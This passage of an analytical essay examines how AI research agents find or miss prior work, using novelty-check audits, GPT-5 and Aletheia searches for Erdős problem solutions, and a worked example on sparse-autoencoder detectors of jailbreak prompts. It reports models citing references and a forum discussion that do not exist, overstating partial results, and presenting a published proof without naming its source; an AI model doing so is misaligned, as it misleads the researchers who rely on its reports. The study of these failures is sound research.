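ClaimNov, the check that Liu and colleagues propose, divides a proposal into between one and four claims. It sorts them into problems, methods, results and resources such as datasets. For each claim, it finds the most similar claims of the same type in earlier papers, and a small model rates how fully each of them covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). A rating r becomes a number e = (r − 1)/4, and the ratings combine with the best match first:

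coverage = (e₁ + ½e₂ + ¼e₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

If a claim had only three matches, rated 4, 3 and 3, its coverage would be (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.125)/1.75, or about 0.64, and its novelty would be 1 minus that, or about 0.36. A weighted average over the claims gives the proposal's score, but no threshold on this score separated new ideas from old ones well enough. Sonnet 4.6 therefore reads the claims, their matches and the abstracts, then gives the verdict by deciding whether a single earlier paper addresses the same core problem with the same core approach.

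The check's results depend heavily on that question. When Liu and colleagues instead rejected a proposal if any earlier paper had established one of its central claims, the check caught all 380 disguises but also rejected 56.8% of the later-published ideas. When they kept the original question but gave the judge the eight nearest abstracts without the claim ratings, false alarms rose from 1.5% to 11.8%.

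The approach has a clearer advantage when only part of a proposal is old. Liu and colleagues took 100 of the later-published ideas and had a model add the main contribution of an earlier paper to each. A check should keep such an idea and credit the earlier paper. ClaimNov kept 91 of the 100, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent, 18 for the first AI Scientist and none for Si's check. On whole proposals, ClaimNov is not clearly better than CoI-Agent. Fourteen of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms came from ideas based on the same paper, and the difference between the two checks is not statistically significant after accounting for this clustering.

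A small human audit casts more serious doubt on the low false alarm rate. Annotators compared 45 of the later-published ideas with the 20 most similar papers in the pool and judged only 28 to be new. By their estimate, about 60% of all 400 ideas were new, so some of the "false alarms" in the table were correct rejections. Si's check still wrongly rejected 24 of the 28 ideas they judged new, while the AI Scientist rejected 11, ClaimNov two and CoI-Agent none. But of the 17 ideas the annotators considered already done, ClaimNov rejected none and CoI-Agent two.

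A separate set of ideas supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.6 had matched 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas to an earlier paper that seemed to contain the whole idea. Liu and colleagues report results for 407 of these. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of the 407, while the judge that read abstracts without claim ratings rejected 55%. The labels are uncertain, and only one annotator checked each idea in the human audit. Still, ClaimNov seems to recognise deliberate copies much better than old ideas that a model came up with on its own. Of the two, a working AI scientist produces mainly the second kind.

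### Why the audit hardly tests the search

Liu and colleagues put the source paper in the pool and ran each check's usual queries on that pool instead of on Semantic Scholar. Each query from the AI Scientist returned ten papers from a pool of at most 20, so even a random query would have returned the source at least half the time. After ten random queries, the chance of never seeing it would be about one in a thousand. The catch rates therefore measure how well a model judges a paper it has already retrieved. They give almost no evidence of whether the agent's own queries would have found the paper on Semantic Scholar, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

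Keyword search can also find the source despite the disguise, at least in a small pool. Liu and colleagues used 347 of the disguised proposals to compare ways of ranking the pool, with the whole proposal as the query, and keyword search put the source first every time. The rewriting had removed shared phrases but left enough technical vocabulary for the source to stand out among 19 older papers. In an index of millions, many other papers would share the same words.

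When the pools were enlarged to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40 proposals at the heaviest level of disguise, down from 35, and 35 at the next level, down from 39. CoI-Agent caught 35 at each of these levels in the larger pools, though it also rejected more proposals whose source was missing. Even the larger pools are far smaller than the published literature, where Shahid and colleagues count hundreds of millions of potential matches. The older experiment by Gupta and Pruthi remains the better guide to the search itself, because it used Semantic Scholar. A fuller test would let each check search a complete index as it stood on a fixed date, and would record separately whether any query returned the source and whether the model then recognised it.

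### Embedding and keyword search find different papers

The audit contains one useful comparison of search methods, though again in small pools. Liu and colleagues ranked the papers by embedding and by BM25, the keyword method, for three kinds of proposal. The disputed claims in the first row come from 160 conference submissions where a reviewer said an earlier paper had already made one of the contributions. The figures show how often each method ranked the right paper first or in the top five.

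| Proposal | Embedding, first | Keyword, first | Embedding, top five | Keyword, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed claim | 37% | 26% | 72% | 72% |
| New idea with a spliced contribution | 7% | 74% | 66% | 96% |
| Disguised paper | 87% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The earlier paper a reviewer cites often resembles the submission as a whole, which suits embedding search. A spliced contribution takes up only part of the proposal, so the vector for the full text mostly reflects the other idea, while keyword search can still pick up a few rare terms from the splice. But the 7% makes embeddings look weaker than they are, because Liu and colleagues chose papers that ranked between fifth and fifteenth by embedding similarity before the splice. The 37% and 26% are probably too low, because some of the labels are wrong. Annotators considered only 59 of 100 sampled disputes genuine, and in a third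 of the sample they did not confirm that the listed paper was the one the reviewer meant.

A check that reads only the top result could miss most of the spliced papers or many of the disputed ones, depending on its search method. Reading five results from both methods would guard against this with little extra work.

ClaimNov's own ranking put the spliced paper first in only 25% of cases and the reviewer's paper first in 21%, even though searching claim by claim is the obvious way to find a contribution that takes up a small part of a proposal. One reason is that the model can search only for claims it has extracted. In the disputed submissions, ClaimNov extracted a claim of the right type for all 42 disputes about a method, but for only 19 of 37 about a problem and 12 of 39 about a resource. If the model leaves out a dataset because it treats the method as the real contribution, the check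 never searches for an earlier version of the dataset.

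## Searching for known solutions to Erdős's mathematical problems

It is hard to know how often a novelty check passes an old idea as new, because few people keep looking for a source once the check has found nothing. Mathematicians do keep looking for earlier solutions to the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of them scattered through papers and letters. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a public website that marks each one as open or solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the site had 565 solved and 652 open problems by August 2026.

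A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) explain that the label roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed. Their coauthor Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 as a graduate student before he found the paper that had solved it, which had the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Problem 707 was even harder to look up because Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem, so Hall's paper could not have mentioned it.

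The list is therefore a useful natural test of search. The agent starts with a fairly exact statement of the problem, but a solution may exist under another name. Professionals and amateurs keep searching after someone announces an AI result, and when they find an older solution, they expose a miss that would normally stay hidden. The test can't reveal every miss, though, because nobody knows how many of the problems listed as open already have a published solution.

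### The October 2025 search

Sawhney's first success was Problem 339. A set A of whole numbers is an additive basis of order r if every sufficiently large integer is the sum of at most r elements of A. The problem asks whether, for every such A, the sums of exactly r distinct elements must make up a non-vanishing share of all integers. The problem comes from a 100-page paper that lists many others and has about 700 citations, so it would take a person a very long time to work out which citing papers matter. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's web page, and it found the solution on the first query.

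He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used thousands of queries to run the search on every problem listed as open. They used the same prompt each time, giving GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and telling it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, despite the "open" label. GPT-5 also helped to filter the responses. The search found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case where GPT-5 pretended to have found a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial results.

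In October 2025 an OpenAI executive presented the ten solutions as new. Bloom corrected him, pointing out that GPT-5 had found them in other people's papers. The report that followed in November describes the work as literature search. That is the more interesting result for the question of what agents can find, because mathematicians had looked for some of these papers and missed them.

### How GPT-5 got from one vocabulary to another

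The solution to Problem 515 uses different vocabulary from the question. Take an entire function f, one that has a derivative everywhere on the complex plane, and suppose it is not a polynomial. Erdős asked whether there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. The answer follows from a 1984 paper about integrals of e^(−F(z)), where F is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never greater than its average around the circle. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. What connects the two is the classical fact that log|f| is subharmonic when f is entire. If F = λ log|f|, then

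e^(−F(z)) = e^(−λ log|f(z)|) = |f(z)|^(−λ)

and both integrals are the same. One detail remained. Wherever f is zero, log|f| falls to minus infinity, so the paper's definition of "subharmonic" has to allow this. GPT-5 pointed out the passages that made the definition clear.

A searcher who knows the classical fact can put "subharmonic function" in a query, while one who doesn't would probably search for the integral as Erdős wrote it, and formulas are hard to search for. Trained knowledge can thus help an agent first to search in the other field's terms and later to recognize that a theorem about F answers a question about f.

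For Problem 750, GPT-5 needed the second kind of help. A partial version of the problem asks for a graph that no finite number of colours can colour properly, but in which any m vertices include at least (½ − ε)m with no edges between them. A 1982 paper proves a slightly different result, in which any m vertices include at least (1 − ε)m that split into two sides with no edges inside either side. The larger side contains at least half of these, or (½ − ε/2)m, which is more than the problem requires. GPT-5 made this deduction during the search without being prompted.

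Other solutions are hard to find because of where they appear. Pommerenke solved Problem 1043, which concerns the shadows that certain regions of the plane cast on a line, in a brief comment between two theorems of a 1961 paper. Even the paper's review in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, does not mention the comment. Most of the underlying work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

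Nikita Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 a less definite task. He and his coauthors had proved a theorem for use in density estimation, where statisticians try to recover a probability distribution from data. For any convex, compact set K of points with d non-negative coordinates, they showed that a set A of at most 2^(8d) points from K is enough to guarantee that every θ in K has a φ in A with

θ_j ≤ 32 φ_j for every coordinate j.

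If the coordinates are the weights of a mixture of distributions, then the density of the mixture with weights θ is, at every point, at most 32 times that of the mixture with weights φ. Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the theorem and its context, which were not yet public, and asked for similar known results in different areas, naming geometry and statistics as examples.

GPT-5 replied that the covering set was essentially an approximate Pareto set from multi-objective optimization, the study of choices that involve several goals at once. Such a set contains an option almost as good on every goal as any available option. The inequality is the same, except that the factor is 1 + ε instead of 32. GPT-5 cited a 2000 paper by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that at first looked unrelated enough for a reader to have taken it for a hallucination. The connection led Zhivotovskiy and his coauthors to extend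 their theorem to factors of 1 + ε. For convex sets, this removed the older bound's dependence on how widely the coordinates range.

The Papadimitriou and Yannakakis paper is foundational in its field, so GPT-5 may have remembered it without searching. The case is good evidence that a model with broad knowledge can name a relevant field, but weaker evidence that it could then find an obscure paper there.

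A model can also give a person the missing term. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions was compact, and its proof relied on the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had not heard of. Knowing the name let him check online that the lemma existed. Later in the same project, GPT-5 Pro gave him a reference that did not exist, by an author who had written on closely related topics. When he complained, it gave him another paper, with the wrong authors' names, that as far as he could tell contained exactly the result he wanted.

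These cases are mostly successes reported by people who had found GPT-5 useful, and half of the report's 14 authors were at OpenAI. The cases show that such searches can work, but not how often.

### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

In the Google DeepMind study *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a mathematics agent named Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open in early December 2025. Aletheia, which checks its own proofs in ordinary mathematical language, returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders reached a firm verdict on 200 of them, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of those 63, 50 answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, which left 13 correct answers to the problems he meant.

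Nine of these 13 problems already had a solution in the literature. Aletheia identified the earlier solution for five. For the other four, it produced its own proof, and people found the earlier solution afterwards. The remaining four of the 13 have seemingly new answers, though two are only partial. The first version of the study reported five new answers and eight old ones, and *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) still quotes those figures. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) uses the revised count of four new answers.

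During the project, as many as nine answers appeared to be new. Feng and colleagues write that this number fell only because of what they found in the literature, never because of an error in the mathematics. To their surprise, sorting out the literature was the longest and hardest part of the work. One of the four rediscovered answers, to Problem 1089, was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

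The nine older solutions also give a rough estimate of how much GPT-5 missed in October. Seven are for problems numbered below 1,000. The October search had succeeded on problems numbered as high as 1079, so these seven problems were probably on the site at the time and GPT-5 had probably been asked about them. If so, it found at most 59% of the existing solutions (10 of 17), since others may still be undiscovered. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, because people found four of the nine only after Aletheia produced a proof they could compare with older work.

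Aletheia's answer to Problem 652 shows how a model can use literature it remembers imperfectly. The problem concerns the number of different distances between points in the plane, and Aletheia solved it with a theorem of Pach and Sharir on how often points and curves can meet. It cited a "Theorem 2.1" that Feng and colleagues could not find, and it gave exponents that differ from those in the real theorem. These errors suggest that it was working from memory rather than from the paper. While the team was writing up the study, somebody else announced a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro that used a more recent result by Mathialagan. The two models used different parts of the literature to answer the same question, as the weak form of the claim predicts, but one run of each model is little evidence for it.

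### Solutions whose source turned up afterwards

Aletheia found a simple counterexample to Problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof tool from the start-up Harmonic, later found the same one together. People discovered only after this second result, and after several checks, that the problem was a variant of one from the 2012 test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone checking whether a research problem is new would naturally search research papers and might never think to look in a school competition.

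Feng and colleagues scanned Aletheia's reasoning logs for all four rediscovered answers to make sure it had not taken the solution directly from the published source. They accept that it may still have absorbed a solution in training or through some intermediate source, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Models trained for mathematics probably see many competition problems in training, so Problem 397 is a plausible example, but the logs are not enough to determine whether this happened. A model whose weights contain an argument without its source can present the argument as its own, and nothing in particular would then prompt it to search for the source.

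People can easily skip the search too, as happened with Problem 333. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős that had already resolved the problem. Aletheia had found the earlier solution a few weeks before, but its team had not yet published the finding. Barreto then asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

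Barreto and Price's prompts may also have mattered. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem's answer was unknown, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. This helps the model find a proof but doesn't prompt it to look for a published one. The October prompt, by contrast, had told GPT-5 to search despite the label.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a community wiki that records AI contributions to Erdős problems. One category is for AI solutions for which people found comparable literature only afterwards. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries from the wiki's final data, which run to 30 June 2026. The first three rows of the table cover entries listed on the wiki as having no significant human involvement.

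| Type of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI solution, no comparable literature identified | 57 |
| AI solution, comparable literature identified afterwards | 24 |
| AI solution that builds on literature known beforehand | 37 |
| AI-assisted search for earlier or related literature | 77 |

Of the 81 solutions in the first two rows, 24 (about 30%) turned out to have comparable earlier work. This figure is rough because a problem can appear in more than one category, and the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified results but leaves out most failed attempts. The 30% is more likely to be too low than too high, since entries can move from the first row to the second as people find more papers.

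Much of AI's contribution to the site has also been literature search. Scientific American reported earlier that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through an enhanced form of literature search.

### Problem 728 and the value of an empty search

In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Aristotle verified that the proof was logically valid, but this check could not show whether anyone had already published it. This time people searched for an earlier solution and found none. Tao wrote that, to the best of the community's knowledge, the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar methods. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, and it appears to draw on ideas of the mathematician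 Carl Pomerance.

The figures from the wiki and the October search allow a rough estimate of what one empty search is worth. Suppose 30% of such solutions have an earlier match, as in the wiki, and a search finds an existing match 59% of the time, the upper estimate for GPT-5 in October. After one empty search, the chance that a match exists is

(0.30 × 0.41) / (0.30 × 0.41 + 0.70) ≈ 15%

so the search halves the doubt but does not remove it. The 30% is probably too low and the 59% too high, and correcting either would raise the result. Problem 728, on the other hand, received much more attention than one search, including from people who know the area well, so its own figure is probably lower.

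Bloom, Tao and others have started to report on the site when GPT-5 or another model fails to find a solution. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely to exist. Repeated runs of one model can miss the same solution, so a specialist in a neighbouring field, or someone who remembers old competition problems, may help more than another search with the same model.

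A searcher also has to know which statement to look for. The community had to reconstruct what Erdős meant in Problem 728, and an earlier author could have solved a different version. Even a perfect search would not show that nobody had thought of the answer. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people discovered all the remaining AI solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because the results seemed too minor.

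### Which form of the claim the cases support

The crudest version of the strong form, that an agent finds only records it learned about in training, fits these cases poorly. GPT-5 would have had to retain from training a passing comment in a 1961 paper that a professional reviewer had overlooked. Such recall is possible but seems unlikely to explain all ten solutions, and running the same prompts without search would help to rule it out.

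The reports don't refute the more careful version of the strong claim, that training must already let the agent form the right query. For Problem 515, the useful knowledge was a textbook fact about log|f|, which GPT-5 almost certainly had before it began. None of the reports describes an agent that started without a concept, learned it from an early result and used it to reach the solution. GPT-5 may have done this in some runs, but a report that gives only the final reference would not show it.

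The weak form has better support. Aletheia found solutions that GPT-5 missed, and there were two routes to Problem 652. Both suggest that different models find different records, although the prompts and tools also differed. Human searchers had the same problem statements and a search engine but missed papers that GPT-5 found, as one would expect if its broader vocabulary helped.

People can share a blind spot too. Problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that everyone who had worked on it began with much the same sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. The case resembles that of fish oil and Raynaud's disease, but the model was looking for a proof, not a paper, so this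 is evidence more about the breadth of its knowledge than about its searches.

In all these cases, the agent had a precise statement, which makes them a favourable test. But an agent given a precise question may still not look for a source. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 for the minimum number of checks that a certain error-correcting code needs in order to avoid a family of patterns built from graphs with n vertices. GPT-5 at first kept answering that it was about n, and at one point cited a forum discussion that did not exist. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least ⌊n/2⌋ checks are necessary. They then found their own construction that needs no more than ⌊n/2⌋ checks, and believed they had settled a question that had interested them for years.

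Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's. After Guruswami and Gopalan learned of the paper, GPT-5 Pro, when asked in a new session whether it knew anything about the question, named Alon's paper and the theorem. GPT-5 had first been asked for the answer, and it gave one without mentioning where it had been published.

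## Records that an agent has no reason to look for

The case of Alon's paper suggests that a model may be able to identify a record but not mention it until somebody asks. The evidence is rough because GPT-5 left the paper out, while GPT-5 Pro, a different version of the model, named it.

With an unknown unknown, an agent cannot ask because it lacks the concept. With an unsought record, it could ask but doesn't, because it thinks the matter is settled, sees no need to search, or fails to recognise its plan as a case of the one in the record. P(Q), the chance that the agent issues a suitable query, therefore has two parts:

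P(Q) = P(C) × P(A | C)

Suppose an agent has the concept it needs to search for a record in 95% of runs, but issues the query in only 5% of those, or 4.75% of all runs. Teaching it the concept perfectly would raise this rate to 5%, while getting it to search in half of the runs where it has the concept would raise it to 47.5%. If the agent instead had the concept in 5% of runs and issued the query in 95% of those, the rate would still be 4.75%, but teaching the concept would help a great deal and getting it to search more often would barely help. A developer who logs only whether the query appeared cannot tell which remedy the agent needs.

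### A plan to detect harmful intent

Suppose an agent working on AI safety has to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including disguised ones. It plans to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "latents" from a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept a person would understand. The plan is sensible because, if some latents respond to harmful intent itself, a detector that uses only those should also work on disguises it wasn't trained on.

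In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published negative results on almost exactly this plan. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared detectors built on sparse autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity directly. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) absent from the training prompts. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector with a single latent could not fit the training prompts. A detector with about 20 latents fitted them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Extra training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probes.

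The 20-latent detector is the one most likely to mislead the agent. It works on prompts like those it was trained on, so an agent that tests it only on such prompts has no reason to look for a report of failure. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes researchers in the same position, who were tricked at first by promising results and saw the improvements disappear when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

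To ask for the DeepMind report, the agent needs several beliefs. The table shows what happens if one is missing.

| Belief the agent needs | What happens without it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders exist | The agent cannot ask about them (unknown unknown) | Supply the concept through training, a survey or a person |
| They may not beat simpler methods | It treats the choice of method as settled | Have it look for evidence against the plan |
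| A search is worthwhile before building anything | It starts the experiment straight away | Make a search a fixed step before experiments |
| The plan is a case of testing a detector on unfamiliar data | It treats the work as content moderation and searches only there | Have it restate the plan in general terms |

This agent plainly has the concept of a sparse autoencoder, so the report as a whole is an unsought record, but part of its content may still be an unknown unknown. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. These probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts too, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information the detector needs. An agent that has never considered this possibility could not search for it by name and would have to come across it while reading about something else.

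The agent could find the report without suspecting failure. A query describing its plan, such as "sparse autoencoder harmful intent", would probably be enough, since the report uses both phrases. A practical question about training sparse autoencoders on chat data might also work, because the team covered that too. However, a retriever that returns short passages could then return the training advice without the negative result. This example is an illustration, and there seems to be no published experiment in which someone gave an agent this plan and recorded whether it found the report.

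Finding the report should change the plan but need not end it. Smith and colleagues do not think sparse autoencoders are useless. Theirs helped them notice formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, which a detector could have used as a shortcut. In a discussion of the report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not make this kind of detector work better on unfamiliar data, so the result is weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. He thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a detector may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the experiment was only one reason the team had changed its view, along with failures on other tasks and known defects in the autoencoders.

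Later evidence has not removed the doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, reports a test of four leading designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An agent that checked only how well its autoencoder reconstructed the data could again mistake such a result for success.

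### When agents decide to search

Many chat systems let the model decide whether a request needs a search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four platforms and had language models score the answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts searched (of 1,000) | Score with search | Same prompts, search disabled | Prompts the model chose not to search |
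|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude ran searches for nearly six times as many prompts as GPT-5.3-chat, so whether a record has any chance of appearing depends heavily on the model. The developer's instructions matter less. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for 169 prompts instead of 140 when Amani and colleagues gave it the search instructions of o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that had run searches for 634.

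Amani and colleagues take the high scores in the last column as a sign that models are quite good at judging when they can do without a search. This is reasonable for ordinary questions, but the scores are weak evidence about records that a model has no reason to look for. The prompts for which the models did not search may have been easier, and the comparison includes no run that forced the models to search on those prompts. A judge would also struggle to mark down an answer for omitting a record that neither the judge nor the model had information about. The prompts came from everyday chats, and an agent with a research task may search more often.

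Training can push a model towards searching too much or too little. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with rewards for correct answers and no penalty for searching. It searched for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Developers sometimes try to prevent this by reducing the reward each time the model searches. Lin and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models this way. When these models skipped the search, they could answer from memory only 36% and 41% of the time.

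AdaSearch, their own method, trains a model to decide explicitly whether it can answer without searching before it does anything else. This raised the two figures to 45% and 53%, so even these models wrongly judged that they could answer in roughly half the cases where they did not search. The true error rate may be somewhat lower, because the scoring required an exact match and could reject a correct answer that was worded differently. These were small models answering factual questions from Wikipedia, and a current frontier model may judge much better when it needs to search.

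The more basic difficulty is that a research plan has no answer key for judging whether a search is necessary. Lin and colleagues could use known answers to create the training labels for AdaSearch. They had the model answer each question several times from memory and marked a search as unnecessary if at least half of the answers were right. An agent planning to build a detector with a sparse autoencoder may correctly conclude that it knows how, and so skip the search that could have shown it why the detector would perform poorly. Searching every time is safer, but the agent still has to choose the query, and a search for "how to train a sparse autoencoder" may not reveal the problem.

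### When agents stop

An agent that does search may stop before it has found what it needs. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark, SeekBench, to measure this in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* They call the evidence from a search good if it is clear and sufficient to answer the question. An ideal agent would answer if and only if it has good evidence.

They applied this standard to 28,493 runs on seven sets of factual questions. A 7-billion-parameter model without search training answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63.1% of runs. The rate was 51.1% when its prompt included worked examples, and 35.3% for agents trained to search through reinforcement learning. But the trained agents failed to answer despite good evidence in 8.5% of runs, compared with 3.0% for the untrained model.

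The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they stopped early and answered without any supporting evidence. Shao and colleagues had removed questions that agents could answer without searching, so the agents could seldom have answered correctly from memory. When the first results were poor, refining the query or following up on a result led to good evidence fastest, while repeating the query barely helped. The language model GPT-4.1-mini labelled the runs. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts, but there were too many runs for people to check them all.

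Planning was the weakest part of the agents' reasoning. For every type of agent, the retrieved evidence supported fewer than a fifth of the planning steps. Some unsupported planning is unavoidable, since agents make their first plan before they retrieve any evidence.

Even the ideal rule would not protect the agent with the sparse autoencoder. Suppose the agent asks how to find latents that correspond to a concept and retrieves two papers that explain this clearly. The evidence is good, so under the rule the agent stops searching. But evidence is sufficient only for the question asked, and this agent never asked whether the detector would work better than a linear probe.

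### Why failed approaches are especially exposed

Researchers often have less reason to write up an approach that failed. Smith and colleagues published their results as informal notes because they did not think the results suited a paper. A month earlier, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks. It also listed several promising studies, each of which examined one example in detail. An agent that searched the literature before then would have found mostly encouraging results, even with good queries.

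Suppose 20 groups try a method and it works for four of them. All four publish, but only four of the 16 groups that failed do. An agent that found every published report would see four successes and four failures, and might estimate a success rate of 50% when the true rate is 20%. An agent that found only three of the published successes and two of the published failures might estimate 60%. Better queries could bring that estimate down to 50% but not to 20%, because the other 12 groups never wrote reports.

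Failures are also harder to name. A method that works usually gets a name that later papers repeat, while a failure may be identified only by the method's name and a description of what went wrong. The title of one of the sparse autoencoder papers is a question about whether the method is useful, and the title of another includes "sanity checks", but neither contains the word "failure" or "negative". The agent could still find both by searching for sparse autoencoders. It would have much more trouble finding an approach that its inventors abandoned before naming it.

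Some results end up inside papers about something else. In the discussion with Marks, another commenter described experiments from 2023 that found that linear probes mostly pick up on spurious correlations. In formal publications, these results appeared only as one figure in a paper on "representation engineering", and the commenter thought in hindsight that they might have deserved their own paper. An agent that searched titles and abstracts could easily miss them.

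The agent's optimism adds to these problems. An agent that expects its plan to succeed naturally asks which data to use and how large the autoencoder should be. Xiao and Yu's instruction to look for evidence against a hypothesis helped most models, but in that work a user had supplied the hypothesis and asked the agent to check it. A research agent may not treat its choice of method as a hypothesis. Records of failure can also do harm. In some runs, a history of dead ends kept agents searching in the wrong area.

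### Training data or retrieval

One remedy is to put records of failure in a model's training data, so that the model can use them in planning without searching for them. This can supply a concept that an agent lacks, or make the agent less confident in a plan that it would otherwise have treated as safe. A search tool can do neither until something leads the agent to use it, unless the system retrieves records automatically.

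Training stops at a fixed date, and agents score lower on facts that appeared afterwards. A model may retain little from a single report, and what it does retain may be inaccurate, as when Aletheia cited a theorem with the wrong exponents. Retrieval gives the agent the exact wording, the date and the source, and lets it look for later corrections.

Training and retrieval cover each other's weaknesses, so one compromise is to have training teach the model that a record exists and leave the contents to retrieval. For this to work, the model must also learn when the record matters. If it learns only that Google DeepMind published something about sparse autoencoders in March 2025, it has no particular reason to look up the report while planning a detector. It might instead learn that somebody has compared sparse autoencoder detectors with linear probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Even without the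 result, this gives the agent a reason to search, because a matter it had treated as settled is now an open question.

A short pointer to a record is easier to repeat in many training documents than the record's full contents. It also goes out of date more slowly, because it remains true that somebody ran the comparison even if a later study overturns the result.

The model also has to recall the pointer at the right moment. Gowers needed only the name of the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma to look it up, but he was already examining a proof that relied on it. A model working on the problem itself may never recall the pointer.

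No experiment seems to have tested this idea directly. Researchers could train three copies of a model, one on the full report, one on a pointer to it and one on neither. They would then give each copy the same plan and search tool, and note whether it searched and whether it changed the plan. If the copy with the pointer did about as well as the copy with the full report, knowing that the record exists would be enough, at least for that kind of record. Existing search benchmarks cannot test this because they give the agent a question to answer.

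### Writing for models

The essayist Gwern Branwen has encouraged people to write for models, meaning to publish what they know partly so that future models will learn from it. The blogger Scott Alexander has discussed the idea with more reservations. The case for it is quite strong for failed experiments. Few people may ever search for a report of one, but a developer can still include it in a model's training data, and every agent built on that model could then benefit. A researcher writing for models would presumably state the method, task and outcome together in plain words, in case the model retains little else.

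A model may learn an interpretation of a result along with the result itself. Many people who discuss the DeepMind report will shorten it to something like "sparse autoencoders don't work". If that version appears in the training data far more often than the original, the model may not learn the qualifications about debugging datasets or Marks's objection. An agent that opens the report can read what the team tested and what they still consider promising, although retrieval doesn't guarantee a fair account either.

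A firm negative belief can also keep an agent from looking for later successes. Smith and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, and they mention a newer design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, that seems to have reduced some known defects. If somebody later builds a version that beats linear probes, an agent that has learned to regard sparse autoencoders as a dead end would have no reason to look for that result, just as the earlier agent had no reason to look for the failure. A pointer is less likely to cause this because the model learns from it that a question exists, but not what the answer is.

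### What Anthropic's automated researchers read

In the largest recent test in alignment research, the agents consulted earlier work, so any failure to find these records would need another explanation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known problems in language models, such as sycophancy and deception. Before the research agents began, four "librarian" agents searched the web, read papers and compiled a shared survey. Each research agent read the survey and made a new web search before every proposal, and had to cite at least five references in its write-up.

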